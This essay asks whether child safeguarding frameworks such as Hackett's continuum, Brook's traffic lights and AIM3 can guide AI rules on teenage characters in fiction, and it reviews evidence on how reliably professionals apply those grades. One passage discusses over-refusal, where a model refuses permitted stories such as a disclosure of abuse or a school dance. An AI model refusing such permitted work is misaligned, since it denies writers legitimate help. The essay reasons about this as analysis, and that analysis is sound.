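# Using child safeguarding frameworks to write AI rules on adolescent characters

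## Two kinds of rule about adolescence

Safeguarding is the work that schools, social services, health services and charities do to protect children from abuse and harm. Part of this work concerns children's own sexual and romantic behaviour. Much of that behaviour is an ordinary part of growing up, but some of it harms other children. To tell the two apart, professionals use graded frameworks, which sort behaviour into levels of concern and recommend a response to each. Companies that build AI models also write rules about adolescence, because people ask the models for stories and many stories include teenagers.

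Both kinds of rule deal with age, consent, power and harm, so a developer might hope to turn the grades that safeguarding professionals already use into rules for how a model writes about characters under 18. The question is whether this can work, and for which parts of the frameworks.

AI developers prohibit sexual content about minors, including in fiction, and they count anyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local age of consent. This prohibition applies throughout, and no safeguarding framework is a reason to relax it. The open question is how a model should treat the other parts of adolescence that a writer might want to depict, such as crushes, jealousy, a changing body, a first relationship that goes badly, or the years after abuse.

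### What a safeguarding grade is for

In *What is safeguarding and child protection?*, the NSPCC, a British children's charity, defines safeguarding broadly to include promoting children's welfare, preventing harm to their health and development, and helping when problems first appear. Child protection is the narrower task of looking after a particular child who is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm.

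In England, many people besides social workers have duties of this kind. *Working together to safeguard children*, statutory guidance from the Department for Education, is addressed to schools, health professionals, police, housing services, charities and sports clubs, among others, and they must follow it unless they have a good reason not to. Schools and colleges also have their own statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education*, and every member of staff must read all of its first part.

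Most of these people are not specialists in sexual development. A teaching assistant or football coach who notices something still has to decide what to do about it, possibly that afternoon. The current edition of the schools guidance, *Keeping children safe in education 2026*, describes children's sexual behaviour as a wide continuum, from normal and developmentally expected to abusive and violent. A graded framework divides such a continuum into levels that a non-specialist can remember. The NSPCC's *Understanding sexualised behaviour in children* uses the researcher Simon Hackett's framework and colours its levels like traffic lights. Green covers developmentally typical behaviour, meaning what adults can expect at a child's age and stage, amber covers problematic behaviour, and red covers harmful behaviour. Professionals elsewhere use similar tools. Queensland's health service publishes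 a *Developmental and Harmful Sexual Behaviour Continuum at a Glance* (2023), and Goodstart, an Australian childcare provider, based its staff guide, the *Responding to Children's Sexual Behaviours Framework* (2026), on a continuum from the Australian Centre for Child Protection.

The colour determines how the adult should respond. For green behaviour, the NSPCC recommends listening calmly and talking with the child about development and healthy relationships. Amber behaviour calls for support to help the child change, protection for any other child involved, and sometimes a written safety plan. For red behaviour, the adult must act at once to keep everyone safe and tell the organisation's child protection lead as soon as possible. In all three cases the children's needs come first, including those of the child whose behaviour caused the concern.

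To choose a colour, the adult considers the ages and developmental stages of everyone involved, whether each of them freely agreed, whether anyone is distressed, and whether one child had power over another. The adult has to find most of this out, and can do so by talking to the children, looking for a pattern over time and asking a colleague. The Department for Education leaves the final decision in each case to the school, based on the professional judgement of its designated safeguarding lead (the staff member responsible for child protection), with help from social care and the police where needed. It says that detailed guidance for every case would not be possible.

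### How a developer's rules reach the page

An AI developer has no safeguarding lead to send each request to, so it shapes the model's writing in advance, mostly through a model specification, a usage policy and classifiers. These work at different points.

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. One public example is the *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Some of its instructions are defaults, which a user can change implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Others are hard rules that neither users nor outside companies building products on the model can override. The ban on sexual content involving minors is one of these, and it has the highest level of authority, which OpenAI calls "root". The version described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised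 the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and both times it changed the guidance on teenage users, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models towards the behaviour in the specification and then tests how closely they match it. The match is imperfect. Training can lag behind a revision, and a model can learn to give the right answers for reasons that fail in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI also says the document is mainly for human readers: staff, users, researchers and policymakers who need to be able to argue about where a line should fall.

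A usage policy also addresses people, but as users of a developer's products. It sets out what they may use those products for and works through consequences. In its *Child safety guidance for developers*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells outside companies that they must comply with its policy when they build on its models, and that they are best placed to deal with the risks of their own products. Its staff also monitor for violations. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page, though that figure covers all violations, not only those concerning children. A usage policy affects who can keep using a model and what products companies are willing to build, but it doesn't change what the model writes.

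A classifier is an automated system that labels text as allowed or disallowed under a policy. It usually runs beside the model and can check the user's request, the model's reply, or both. Its label can determine whether a reply reaches the user or whether an account is reviewed. Developers want this second check because training a model to refuse does not stop people from asking for disallowed content. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, OpenAI reports that some users still try to obtain such material from models trained to refuse it, and that the company works to detect, block and report those attempts. Classifiers can also check images. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI released one in November 2026 that detects child abuse images and offered it free to vetted organisations.

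Staff therefore have to be able to interpret a rule about adolescent characters, and customers have to be able to see what it forbids. The people who train the model and the classifier have to be able to apply it to thousands of examples and get nearly the same answer each time. If the model and the classifier learn different versions of the rule, the user may see a harmless scene begin and then disappear.

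### Two requests

Suppose one user asks a model for a short story about a first crush at a school dance, and another asks for sexual detail about two 16-year-olds. A workable rule clearly has to let the model write the first and make it refuse the second. It is harder to state the difference between them in terms that also sort the thousands of less obvious requests.

The test that safeguarding seems to offer, "is this normal for the age?", does not separate the two requests. A crush is normal at 14, but professionals also regard some sexual activity between older adolescents as developmentally typical. The NSPCC includes consensual sex between two 15-year-olds in its advice on green behaviour, and suggests that the pair might benefit from a conversation about contraception and consent. The law does not separate the requests either, because the age of consent in England is 16 and the couple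 in the second request might be doing nothing unlawful. A model that decided what to write from the grade alone would grade both requests green and write both.

The grade is good advice for a youth worker, who has two actual teenagers to look after and could frighten them away from help by treating them as offenders. The second request involves no actual teenagers. It comes from someone who wants a sexual text about minors, and the only decision is whether to produce it. The youth worker judges an event, while the model has to judge a depiction, which is how a text presents a person or an event. A text can present the same event in very different ways or leave it out.

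The grade is also misleading at the other end of the scale. A novelist may want to write a chapter in which a girl tells her teacher that an older boy has been abusing her. The boy's conduct is red under any framework, but the chapter needs no sexual detail, and a model that refused to write it because of the red grade would block one of the more useful things fiction can do for a young reader. Refusing a request that the rules permit is called over-refusal. A developer could avoid nearly every dangerous error by barring romance for all characters under 18, but that would also rule out school dance scenes and a large part of young adult fiction.

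The two kinds of rule also differ in how much they can leave to judgement. The Department for Education can stop at principles because a trained person will apply them. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or intentions. It therefore wants rules concrete enough that one reader can answer a realistic request and another can tell whether the answer clearly follows or breaks the rules, though it allows for judgement at the margins. A phrase such as "consider the balance of power" is a sensible prompt for a social worker with a case file, but it is much less clear whether it can meet OpenAI's standard when the people are invented.

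### Whose age?

Rules about age also go wrong when the drafter doesn't specify whose age they concern. When a model writes about a teenager, up to four people can be involved: the character, the user, the author and the persona the model plays.

A character in a story has only the age that the text states or implies, and has no interests of their own that an adult could protect. The prohibition on sexual content depends on the character's age, so it applies even when the person asking is 45.

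The user is a real person who may be a child, and developers have separate rules for that case. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the product that starts automatically when OpenAI's system estimates that the user is under 18, or when the user gives an age between 13 and 17. Its extra protections depend on the user, so they would apply even to a story in which every character was an adult.

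The author is whoever composed the text or is directing its composition. This is often the user, but a student may paste in a page by a novelist and ask for a translation. Authorship matters to some rules. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or tidy up certain material that they would not write from scratch, reasoning that the user already has it and the added risk is small. It makes no exception for sexual content involving minors, whoever wrote it.

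The persona is the role in which the model itself speaks. In roleplay, which is interactive fiction where the user, the model or both talk as characters, the model may answer as "I" for hours. Whatever the plot, OpenAI says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenage users, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These limits on the persona depend on the user's age, so they apply even when the conversation includes no fictional teenager.

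Three examples show how these distinctions combine. When an adult novelist wants help writing a 15-year-old's first crush, the novelist is both user and author, and the only minor is the character. When a 15-year-old asks the model to play her boyfriend, the user is a minor, even if the boyfriend is written as an adult. A 15-year-old who wants to know how to tell a classmate that he likes her is asking for advice, not fiction. Safeguarding frameworks were built for questions like his, where a real child is asking and, ideally, a sensible adult is answering.

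Sometimes two of the four are the same person. A user may ask for a story about a girl whose situation is her own, and may not say so until several messages later, or ever. There is then a real child to look after, and the AI has to decide how to respond to her, as a youth worker would, as well as what to write.

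## How professionals grade adolescent behaviour

Professionals began to recognise sexual abuse by children as a distinct problem in the late 1980s, and at first they borrowed most of their ideas from work with adult sex offenders. As a result, Cairns, Hackett and Rabe (2026) write in *Into the conceptual “sin bin”*, many practitioners assumed that a child who harmed another child was on the way to becoming an adult offender. A 1985 estimate suggested that one "adolescent sex offender" might commit hundreds of offences over a lifetime. These assumptions contradicted the youth justice principles that emerged in the 1990s, which recognised that most young people grow out of offending.

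Simon Hackett, a Durham University researcher whose framework the NSPCC uses, proposed the term "harmful sexual behaviour" in 2004. The term describes a child's behaviour, which can change, and avoids labelling the child as a type of person. He introduced his continuum in 2010.

Professionals can do harm by underreacting or overreacting. *What works for whom, under what circumstances, and why* (Thomson, Barter and colleagues, 2026) cites data from 42 police forces in England and Wales, in which 52% of recorded child sexual offences involved an alleged perpetrator aged 10 to 17. A school that dismisses such behaviour leaves other children unprotected. But Hackett and colleagues found that, of 700 young people referred by professionals for harmful sexual behaviour, 66% had themselves experienced some form of abuse, so a school that responds only with punishment may be punishing a child who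 has been abused.

### The five levels of Hackett's continuum

Hackett's 2010 continuum runs from normal through inappropriate, problematic and abusive to violent. The NSPCC's guidance and the Scottish Government's *Working with children and young people who have displayed harmful sexual behaviour* describe the features of each level.

Behaviour is normal when it is developmentally expected and socially acceptable, and when all the children involved want it, take part on equal terms and make decisions together. The NSPCC grades this behaviour green, which calls for calm listening and conversation. It also accepts that children who are experimenting will sometimes make mistakes, and that these are not necessarily a serious concern. An adult who is unsure should still tell the child protection lead, because a pattern may appear only when several people compare what they have seen.

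Inappropriate behaviour is often a single incident that falls outside what adults expect at that age. It can also be something that a group of friends accepts but other people would not, or ordinary behaviour in the wrong place, such as affection that nobody would notice at a party but that may be unsuitable in a classroom. The children have generally agreed to it and take part equally.

At the problematic level, the behaviour is unusual for the child's stage of development and socially unexpected, and it may be compulsive. Consent may be unclear, or one child may have more power than the other, but there is no overt victimisation. The NSPCC colours this level and the previous one amber and recommends support to stop the behaviour escalating. It also warns that problematic behaviour can be a sign of trauma or abuse, so the adult also has to consider what may have happened to the child.

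Hackett describes abusive behaviour as having "victimising intent or outcome", so a child can behave abusively without meaning to hurt anyone. It typically involves misuse of power, coercion or force, and the other child has not given informed consent or was not free to give it. The violent level covers physically violent and highly intrusive sexual abuse, where the violence may be part of the motive. Both levels are rated red. The adult must protect everyone immediately, and the child protection lead then considers whether the child who caused the harm is also at risk. A safety plan for red behaviour involves parents and other agencies.

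The Scottish Government describes the responses as a continuum too, ranging from general teaching about consent and relationships to assessment, advice for parents, extra teaching for the child, local therapeutic help and specialist services. For the small number of young people who commit serious sexual offences and remain a risk, several agencies manage each case together under public protection arrangements.

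Some behaviour falls between two levels, and a child can move up or down the levels. For example, an inappropriate act becomes problematic if a child repeats it regularly. The Scottish Government adds that behaviour often de-escalates as the child matures and starts to understand how it affects others.

### What moves a case between levels

Seven criteria do most of the work in these descriptions: developmental expectation, mutuality, consent, power, coercion, compulsion and context.

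Developmental expectation comes first because behaviour that is typical at 15 may be problematic or harmful at eight. Age is only a rough guide to development, and the NSPCC tells adults to consider ability as well. In its companion page on healthy development, the NSPCC notes that children with a learning disability usually develop much like other children up to the age of six, but may differ more as they get older. Adults should also ask whether the behaviour is out of character for the child, even if it is common at that age.

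Consent and mutuality are easy to confuse. Consent means that each person agreed. The Department for Education defines it as having the freedom and capacity to choose, and adds that a person can withdraw it at any time. Mutuality means that the children understood what was happening in the same way and had an equal part in it. A younger child may agree to a "game" that the older child understands quite differently, in which case they appear to agree but the activity isn't mutual.

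Besides the general age of consent, the law in England sets a lower limit of 13, below which a child can never consent to sexual activity. But the Department for Education also tells schools to distinguish consensual activity between children of similar age from anything that involves a power imbalance, coercion or exploitation. Professionals therefore can't grade behaviour by legal age alone, or by the seriousness of the act alone, since even a kiss can be a sexual assault if the other person did not consent.

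Power often comes from age. The Department for Education says sexual behaviour between children may be harmful if there is a significant age difference, "typically more than two years", or if one child has reached puberty and the other has not. It adds that a younger child can abuse an older one, for instance if the older child is disabled or physically smaller. The two-year figure is therefore a reason to look closely at a case, but isn't enough to decide it.

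The NSPCC gives coercion more weight than differences in age or ability. It says that children of different ages or abilities "might" be showing problematic or harmful behaviour, but it treats any behaviour involving force, coercion, bribery or threats as harmful. One threat can therefore outweigh reassuring facts such as equal ages and a long friendship.

To assess compulsion, the NSPCC looks for behaviour that is obsessive, persistent or long-standing. Compulsion can raise the grade even when no other child is involved, because the behaviour may be taking over the child's own life.

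Context is the loosest of the seven, and includes whether the behaviour happened in public or private and what the people around the child regard as acceptable. Crude language is a good test case. The Scottish Government points out that sexualised language is rarely sexually motivated and would not typically count even as inappropriate, unless a child uses it deliberately to sexualise or degrade someone. The Department for Education lists sexual remarks and jokes among its examples of sexual harassment, which it defines as unwanted conduct, and tells schools never to pass harassment off as banter. The two positions are compatible if the adult considers not just the words but who they were aimed at and whether that person wanted to hear them.

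The Department for Education says that every incident in which pupils share nude images of a child needs a safeguarding response, even if the pupils agreed to it. Staff consider age, coercion and vulnerability when they decide how strong that response should be.

A shorter check goes back to Chaffin, Letourneau and Silovsky, who published six warning signs in 2002. The NSPCC's *Harmful Sexual Behaviour Framework* (2019) reproduces them, as does the Scottish Government. An adult should be concerned if the behaviour:

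- happens more often than would be expected at that stage of development
- interferes with the child's development
- involves coercion, intimidation or force
- goes with emotional distress
- takes place between children of different ages or developmental abilities
- keeps recurring in secret after carers have intervened.

Under the Scottish guidance, any one of these signs may justify a more detailed assessment. The signs help an adult notice a case but not grade it. Neither the Scottish Government nor the NSPCC offers a scoring formula for grading, so the adult has to weigh the criteria against each other, and two careful adults may grade the same case differently.

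### The 2024 revision

Hackett revised the continuum in 2024, replacing its five levels with three domains. Thomson, Hackett and colleagues define them as follows. Developmentally expected behaviour is appropriate to a child's age, ability, stage of development and understanding, and is typical of peers of similar maturity. Inappropriate behaviour falls outside the typical range for the child's stage, or is expected behaviour shown in a way or context that creates problems. Harmful behaviour harms the child or others, or may be abusive towards others.

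The word "normal" is gone, and "problematic" is no longer a separate level. *Effectiveness of interventions for children and young people* (Campbell, Barter and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle section as "developmentally concerning or inappropriate", which suggests that most of the old problematic level now belongs there. The old abusive and violent levels appear to have merged into "harmful".

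The definition of harm has also changed, though more subtly. The 2010 version used victimisation to separate abusive behaviour from problematic behaviour. The new definition includes harm to the child who displays the behaviour, so a compulsive habit that hurts nobody else could now count as harmful rather than only problematic. These short definitions don't mention consent, power or coercion, so anyone applying them has to add those criteria when deciding what is abusive or what creates a problem.

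One argument for the revision is proportionality. Thomson and colleagues warn against applying research on serious adolescent offenders, most of it about older boys in the justice system, to the much larger group of children whose behaviour is inappropriate but not criminal. Using three domains separates these groups without requiring anyone to distinguish "inappropriate" from "problematic" behaviour. Campbell, Barter and colleagues (2026) say in a related report, *Interventions for children and young people displaying sexually inappropriate and harmful behaviour*, that the framework was developed through extensive consultation with practitioners, policymakers and researchers. Hackett, who developed the framework, is also a co-author of that report, so this account is not independent.

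Official guidance has not yet adopted the revision. By 26 March 2026 the NSPCC had marked its page on sexualised behaviour as under review because of the revision, but the page still listed the 2010 levels. The 2026 edition of the schools guidance in England still describes a range from normal through inappropriate and problematic to abusive or violent. An AI developer who wrote "problematic" into a rule today would be using a level that Hackett has dropped but most English schools still use.

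### Traffic lights

The best-known colour-coded tool is Brook's *Sexual Behaviours Traffic Lights*, which sorts behaviours into green, orange and red for each age group up to 18. Brook, a British sexual health charity for young people, worked with professionals and young people to adapt it for the UK from an Australian tool by Family Planning Queensland, now called True Relationships & Reproductive Health. The traffic lights start from particular behaviours at particular ages, so a busy teacher can use them more quickly than Hackett's continuum, which mainly describes features that any behaviour might have. The full tool is available only after training, but Brook publishes the criteria for each colour.

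Green behaviour is typical for the child's age, curious and light-hearted. The children enjoy it, agree to it and are equals in age, size and ability, and an adult can easily distract them from it. Orange behaviour causes concern because of how long, how often or how intensely it goes on, because it is unusual for the age, because the children are unequal, or because it puts someone's health or safety at risk. Red behaviour may be compulsive, coercive, degrading, secretive or manipulative, or involve bribery or trickery.

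Some criteria appear under more than one of the three colours, so in places only a judgement of degree separates them. For example, inequality of age or power makes behaviour orange, while a "significant" difference makes it red. Behaviour that doesn't fit the child's stage of development can also be orange or red.

All three colours call for a response. Red means immediate protection and follow-up support, and orange means monitoring and targeted support. Green behaviour is no cause for alarm, but in Brook's account it is an opportunity to talk, explain and provide support. A 14-year-old with a first girlfriend may well have questions, and a relaxed conversation now is likely to go better than one after something has gone wrong.

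Brook updated the tool in April 2026, with more guidance on how to respond and a broader range of behaviours, including digital ones. Brook trains adults to consider what a behaviour may be communicating and why the child is showing it, and to notice how their own values affect their decisions. It reports that 97% of the people it has trained feel more confident as a result, but that figure doesn't measure whether two of them would choose the same colour for the same behaviour.

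### The Layered Continuum

Australian practitioners have also developed a more detailed tool. According to *Harmful Sexual Behaviours*, the Australian Centre for Child Protection consulted about 60 professionals in Western Australia and found that existing models did not suit the state's services or their trauma-informed approach, which takes account of what a child may have been through. Paton and Bromfield (2022) published the first version of the new tool, and the current version appears in *Layered Continuum for Understanding HSB 2025* (Paton and Bromfield, 2025).

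The framework has five bands: developmentally appropriate, developmentally inappropriate, concerning, very concerning, and serious or extreme. In each band, the adult looks at the behaviour itself, the consent and respect between the children, the emotions involved, and the pattern over time.

The layer on consent makes finer distinctions than Hackett's levels. In the first band, the children share an understanding of what they are doing and neither has power over the other, although they may be below the legal age of consent. The second band can include a teenager who goes along with something to fit in, without pressure from anyone else. From the third band on, the children may differ in how they understand the behaviour or what they get from it, and coercion becomes common in the fourth.

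Emotion, the more unusual layer, is generally positive or neutral in the first band. In the second, a child may be embarrassed, especially if someone finds out. The three highest bands all include no visible emotion, very intense emotion, conflicting emotions or unexpected ones. A child in the third band may also feel guilt or remorse, while in the fourth and fifth any distress may be more about being caught than about the other child.

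This makes emotion useful but risky as evidence. Paton and Bromfield warn that shame can come out as anger or hostility, particularly in children with a history of trauma, and that a disabled child may simply be confused. An adult who expects visible remorse could therefore misjudge the children who most need help. Guilt is also an unreliable sign of wrongdoing. Queensland Health lists embarrassment and guilt among the feelings that can accompany developmentally expected behaviour.

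The pattern layer describes what happens after an adult steps in. In the second band, one explanation or a clear boundary is often enough to stop the behaviour. Concerning behaviour is typically repeated. Very concerning behaviour is likely to persist despite targeted help, sometimes in secret, and may involve several children in different places. Behaviour in the highest band is likely to continue unless the child gets specialist therapy. An adult who has seen only one incident cannot complete this layer, so the first grade is provisional, and the child's response to help is part of the evidence.

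The tools also differ in what they call harmful. Paton and Bromfield (2024) use "harmful sexual behaviours" as an umbrella term, which in the 2025 version covers everything from the third band up. The NSPCC uses the term only for behaviour graded red.

| Framework | Levels, from least to most concern | Levels called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hackett's 2010 continuum | Normal, inappropriate, problematic, abusive, violent | Abusive and violent, as the NSPCC uses the term |
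| Hackett's 2024 revision | Developmentally expected, inappropriate, harmful | Harmful |
| Brook's traffic lights | Green, orange, red | Red |
| Layered Continuum | Developmentally appropriate, developmentally inappropriate, concerning, very concerning, serious or extreme | Concerning and above |

### Two pupils start dating

Suppose a form tutor notices that two pupils, Beth and Amir, have started going out. They eat lunch together and message each other in the evenings, and on Saturday they went to the cinema. Nothing sexual has happened, so strictly speaking these tools hardly apply, but the criteria still help the tutor think about the relationship.

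In the first version of the case, Beth and Amir are both 15, an age at which adults expect pupils to date. They are equals, both are happy with the relationship, and their friends and parents know about it. The tutor need only be friendly and available, and perhaps make sure the pair get the same lessons on healthy relationships as everyone else. All the frameworks would put this at the lowest level.

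Now suppose Amir is 17 and Beth is 13. They still only have lunch, send messages and go to the cinema. The gap is twice the Department for Education's two-year marker. That marker is about sexual behaviour, but the reasons behind it apply here too. Amir may have a car and money from a job. Beth may be flattered by the attention and find it hard to say no to him. They are probably at different stages of development and may have different ideas of what the relationship is.

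The tutor can't choose a colour from the ages alone. Under Brook's criteria the inequality could be orange or red, and the NSPCC also leaves both open. But the tutor clearly needs to do more than be friendly and available, and should take the case to the designated safeguarding lead, who can find out how the two met, what Beth understands and whether her parents know.

In the third version both pupils are 15 again, so age raises no concern. Amir insists on reading Beth's messages, threatens to end the relationship whenever she sees her friends, and has told her to keep it secret. Beth says she is fine with all this, but her agreement doesn't count for much because she gave it under threat. Under the NSPCC's guidance, coercion is harmful at any age, and Amir's behaviour matches the red criteria even though there has been no sexual act. A school would probably treat it as possible abuse within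 a relationship and act to protect Beth.

The secrecy is harder to interpret than the threats. Brook lists secretive behaviour under red, but Chaffin, Letourneau and Silovsky describe a narrower sign, which is behaviour that recurs in secret after carers have intervened. Teenagers hide relationships for many reasons. Beth's parents might forbid her to date, or, if the couple were two boys, neither might have come out. The tutor needs to know who wanted the secrecy and what that person fears would happen without it.

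Lunch, messages and the cinema appear in all three versions. The grade changed because of the two pupils' relationship to each other and how one of them treated the other. This is encouraging for anyone drafting rules about fiction, because most of the criteria can describe a relationship without referring to sex. It is not yet known how well they work for invented people.

### What the guides leave out

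The first version of the case also shows that the frameworks, which were built to detect concern, offer little once a professional has found nothing wrong. The six warning signs all describe behaviour outside the healthy range, and behaviour counts as healthy if none of them applies. In the Layered Continuum, the entry on pattern for the lowest band states only that the child's sexual expression has been developmentally appropriate, which repeats the band's name. The higher bands get several sentences on pattern.

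The schools guidance on harmful sexual behaviour mentions puberty mainly as a way to measure the gap between two children, when one has reached it and the other has not. Romance appears mostly as a source of risk or as a topic for a talk about healthy relationships. These guides have little reason to describe a voice that breaks in the middle of a school play, a crush on someone who never notices, or the loneliness of a 16-year-old whose friends have all paired off, because none of these needs a safeguarding response. Including them would also make the forms longer for busy professionals.

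Research has the same slant, for equally good reasons. In their review of interventions, Campbell and colleagues exclude studies that deal only with developmentally expected behaviour, because nobody needs an intervention for it. Cairns and colleagues attribute this kind of attention to a wider tendency among adults to think of a child as a future adult whose sexuality needs managing. They argue that protective language can hide what the child's life is like now.

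The grading tools are least detailed where a model would need the most help with ordinary teenage characters. They give a developer a good deal of material on pressure and unequal power, but very little on how to write about a 14-year-old who is jealous because her best friend has a boyfriend. The NSPCC publishes separate advice on typical development and healthy relationships, and refers adults to it for more detail.

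## How far professionals agree on the grades

A developer who based a model's rules on safeguarding grades would also build in any disagreement among the professionals who apply those grades. Schools and social services use the frameworks widely, but there is little research on how often trained people give the same case the same grade.

### Reliability and validity

A grading tool is reliable if it gives consistent results. The most important kind of reliability here is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people give the same case the same grade. A tool is valid if its grades are right, so that behaviour graded red is harmful and behaviour graded green is typical for the age. If every teacher in a school graded any kiss between two willing 15-year-olds red, their grades would be perfectly reliable but wrong. But when two teachers give the same case different grades, at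 least one must be wrong, so poor reliability limits the tool's validity.

A simple percentage overstates agreement, because two people who chose colours at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers grade the same 100 incidents. The first grades 50 green, 30 amber and 20 red, and the second grades 60 green, 20 amber and 20 red. If they had assigned colours at random in those proportions, both would be expected to choose green for 30% of incidents (0.50 × 0.60), amber for 6% and red for 4%, which makes 40% agreement by chance. They actually agree on 70 incidents. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, which means the teachers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and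 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly all the cases are alike, which would be a problem in any study of ordinary teenage behaviour. If two teachers each grade 90 incidents green and 10 amber, they would be expected to agree on 82 of the 100 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is still only 0.44. A fair test therefore needs a mixture of cases, including some near the boundaries between grades.

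The basic version of kappa also counts a disagreement between green and red the same as one between green and amber. A weighted version penalises the larger gap more heavily, which suits safeguarding because a case that should be red needs action the same day.

### The Brook tool in Cornwall

In 2015, the council in Cornwall commissioned half-day training in Brook's traffic lights for people who work with children. King-Hill (2021) evaluated the training in three stages in *Assessing sexual behaviours in children and young people*. All 436 people who had attended by then filled in a questionnaire, 60 of them answered a second questionnaire more than six months after the training, and 13 volunteered for interviews.

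The participants liked the training. In the first questionnaire, 98% agreed that they would be able to apply what they had learned. Later they reported more confidence in responding to sexual behaviour, referring children to other services and discussing cases across agencies. However, they lacked a shared understanding with agencies that hadn't had the training. One participant, whose organisation had sent all its volunteers on the course, called the tool "a good way of not going on a personal judgement".

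Participants described behaviour they had met in their work and the colour they had given it. King-Hill found that some of these grades were too severe and others too lenient. In the lenient cases, participants had graded amber behaviour green, or red behaviour amber. One designated safeguarding lead graded a case of online grooming amber, which meant gathering information instead of acting at once.

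Other participants saw concerns that had little basis in the tool. A social worker included a teenager's sexuality among amber issues, and one participant graded a young person amber for their choice of clothing. The 2013 version of the tool mentioned sudden changes in dress as a possible sign of risk, along with signs such as going missing. The participant may have half remembered that entry, but it refers to a change in how a particular child dresses, not to a type of clothing.

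King-Hill attributes many of these mistakes to gaps and ambiguities in the tool. No list can include every behaviour, and people relied on their own assumptions when the behaviour they were grading was missing. They could also misread the entries that were there. One participant took a green entry about teenagers' interest in pornography to mean that the tool condoned its use, when the advice for green was only to offer information.

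Another difficulty was that the 2013 version put 13-year-olds in two age bands, 9 to 13 and 13 to 17. Sexual activity was red in the younger band but green in the older one if it was consensual and between peers of similar age and development. Two users could therefore have followed the tool carefully and still given the same case opposite colours.

The Cornwall study evaluated training and did not measure inter-rater reliability. Each participant described different cases, so nobody can calculate a kappa or even a simple rate of agreement from the results. King-Hill also had only short descriptions to compare with the tool's lists, and participants who knew the child may have had reasons for their grades that they didn't write down. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the training may well have reduced mistakes. It does show that confident, trained people still made mistakes,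 though most were small. In the examples King-Hill analysed, participants graded some red behaviour as amber but never as green.

### The evidence behind the colours

Even if everyone applied the Brook tool identically, its colour grades would still need evidence to support them. King-Hill (2022), in *Knowledge translation and evidence-informed policy challenges*, traced the grades to the Queensland original, whose developers combined published research with the experience of parents and professionals. Of the 16 published sources King-Hill lists, seven are American, seven are Australian and only one is British, a review of the risks that children face online. The list includes a survey of how often particular behaviours occur, but it asked 1,114 American mothers about children aged two to 12, so it is little help in grading the behaviour of a 15-year-old.

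When adapting the tool, Brook held seminars and consulted experts and professionals who worked with children. King-Hill found no sign that anyone had reviewed the tool specifically for British social and legal conditions, and nobody had evaluated the British version before the Cornwall study. Britain also had no up-to-date baseline for normal sexual behaviour in childhood. Without one, an adult who calls something "expected at this age" is relying largely on professional opinion.

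This weakness became public in 2014. A parliamentary committee criticised the green entry on consensual sex between teenagers because its age band began at 13, below the age of consent, and newspapers reported that teachers were being told such behaviour was normal. Staff were supposed to respond with conversation and information, so the entry was hardly an endorsement. King-Hill argues that better evidence for the categories might have helped Brook defend them.

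The colours may still be right. King-Hill regards the tool as useful because no other gave different professions a common language for a first response, though the study recommends revising it. But a developer who copied the lists into a rule would be relying mainly on consultation, with little direct research on British teenagers to support them.

### Fifty-six people score the same cases

Researchers in Norway have directly measured how far professionals agree when they use AIM3, a more elaborate tool and the third version of the British Assessment, Intervention, Moving-on model. Practitioners use it to assess young people aged 12 to 18 who have shown harmful sexual behaviour. They score 25 factors, including past trauma, parental supervision and the behaviour itself, as 0, 2 or 4 according to the level of concern. The factors are grouped into five domains, and each domain's total falls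 into a green, amber or red band.

In *Interrater reliability and experiences of Assessment, Intervention, and Moving-on 3 Assessment Model*, Jensen, Askeland and Bjørknes (2022) asked 56 practitioners to score the same three written vignettes soon after AIM3 training. Two-thirds were psychologists or social workers, and the group averaged nearly 18 years of professional experience. Each vignette was up to four pages long, drew on anonymised information from real cases, and took participants about two hours.

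Because AIM3 produces numerical scores, Jensen and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead of kappa. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases rather than between the people scoring them. The team counted values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. For one practitioner working alone, the ICC was 0.547 across the 25 factors and 0.697 across the domain totals, both moderate. Agreement varied a great deal among the five domains.

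| Domain | ICC for one practitioner | 95% confidence interval | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 0.280 | 0.084 to 0.941 | Poor |
| Non-sexual behaviour | 0.331 | 0.108 to 0.952 | Poor |
| Developmental | 0.785 | 0.489 to 0.993 | Good |
| Environment and family | 0.804 | 0.517 to 0.994 | Good |
| Self-regulation | 0.729 | 0.412 to 0.991 | Moderate |

The practitioners agreed fairly well about a young person's family and development, but poorly about the sexual behaviour that had led to the assessment. Jensen and colleagues call this "disquieting", since the two domains with the weakest agreement are the ones most specific to harmful sexual behaviour.

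The choice of cases may partly explain the low ICC of 0.280. The ICC falls when cases resemble each other, just as kappa falls when nearly every case is green, and all three vignettes scored fairly high on sexual behaviour. The estimate is also very imprecise because there were only three cases, and its interval in the table runs from almost no agreement to excellent agreement. It would be unwise to treat the figure as settled before testing the sexual behaviour scores again with more varied cases.

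Groups score more reliably than individuals because individual quirks partly cancel out. The average of all 56 practitioners' scores for sexual behaviour had an ICC of 0.956, and Jensen and colleagues recommend scoring in collaboration. No school could assemble a panel that large, but the gain for smaller groups can be calculated. If r is the ICC for one person, the average of k people's scores has an ICC of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.280, two people would reach 0.44, three would reach 0.54, and it would take eight to reach the "good" range. Colleagues who discuss a case might do better than averaging, or one persuasive person might lead everyone to the same mistake.

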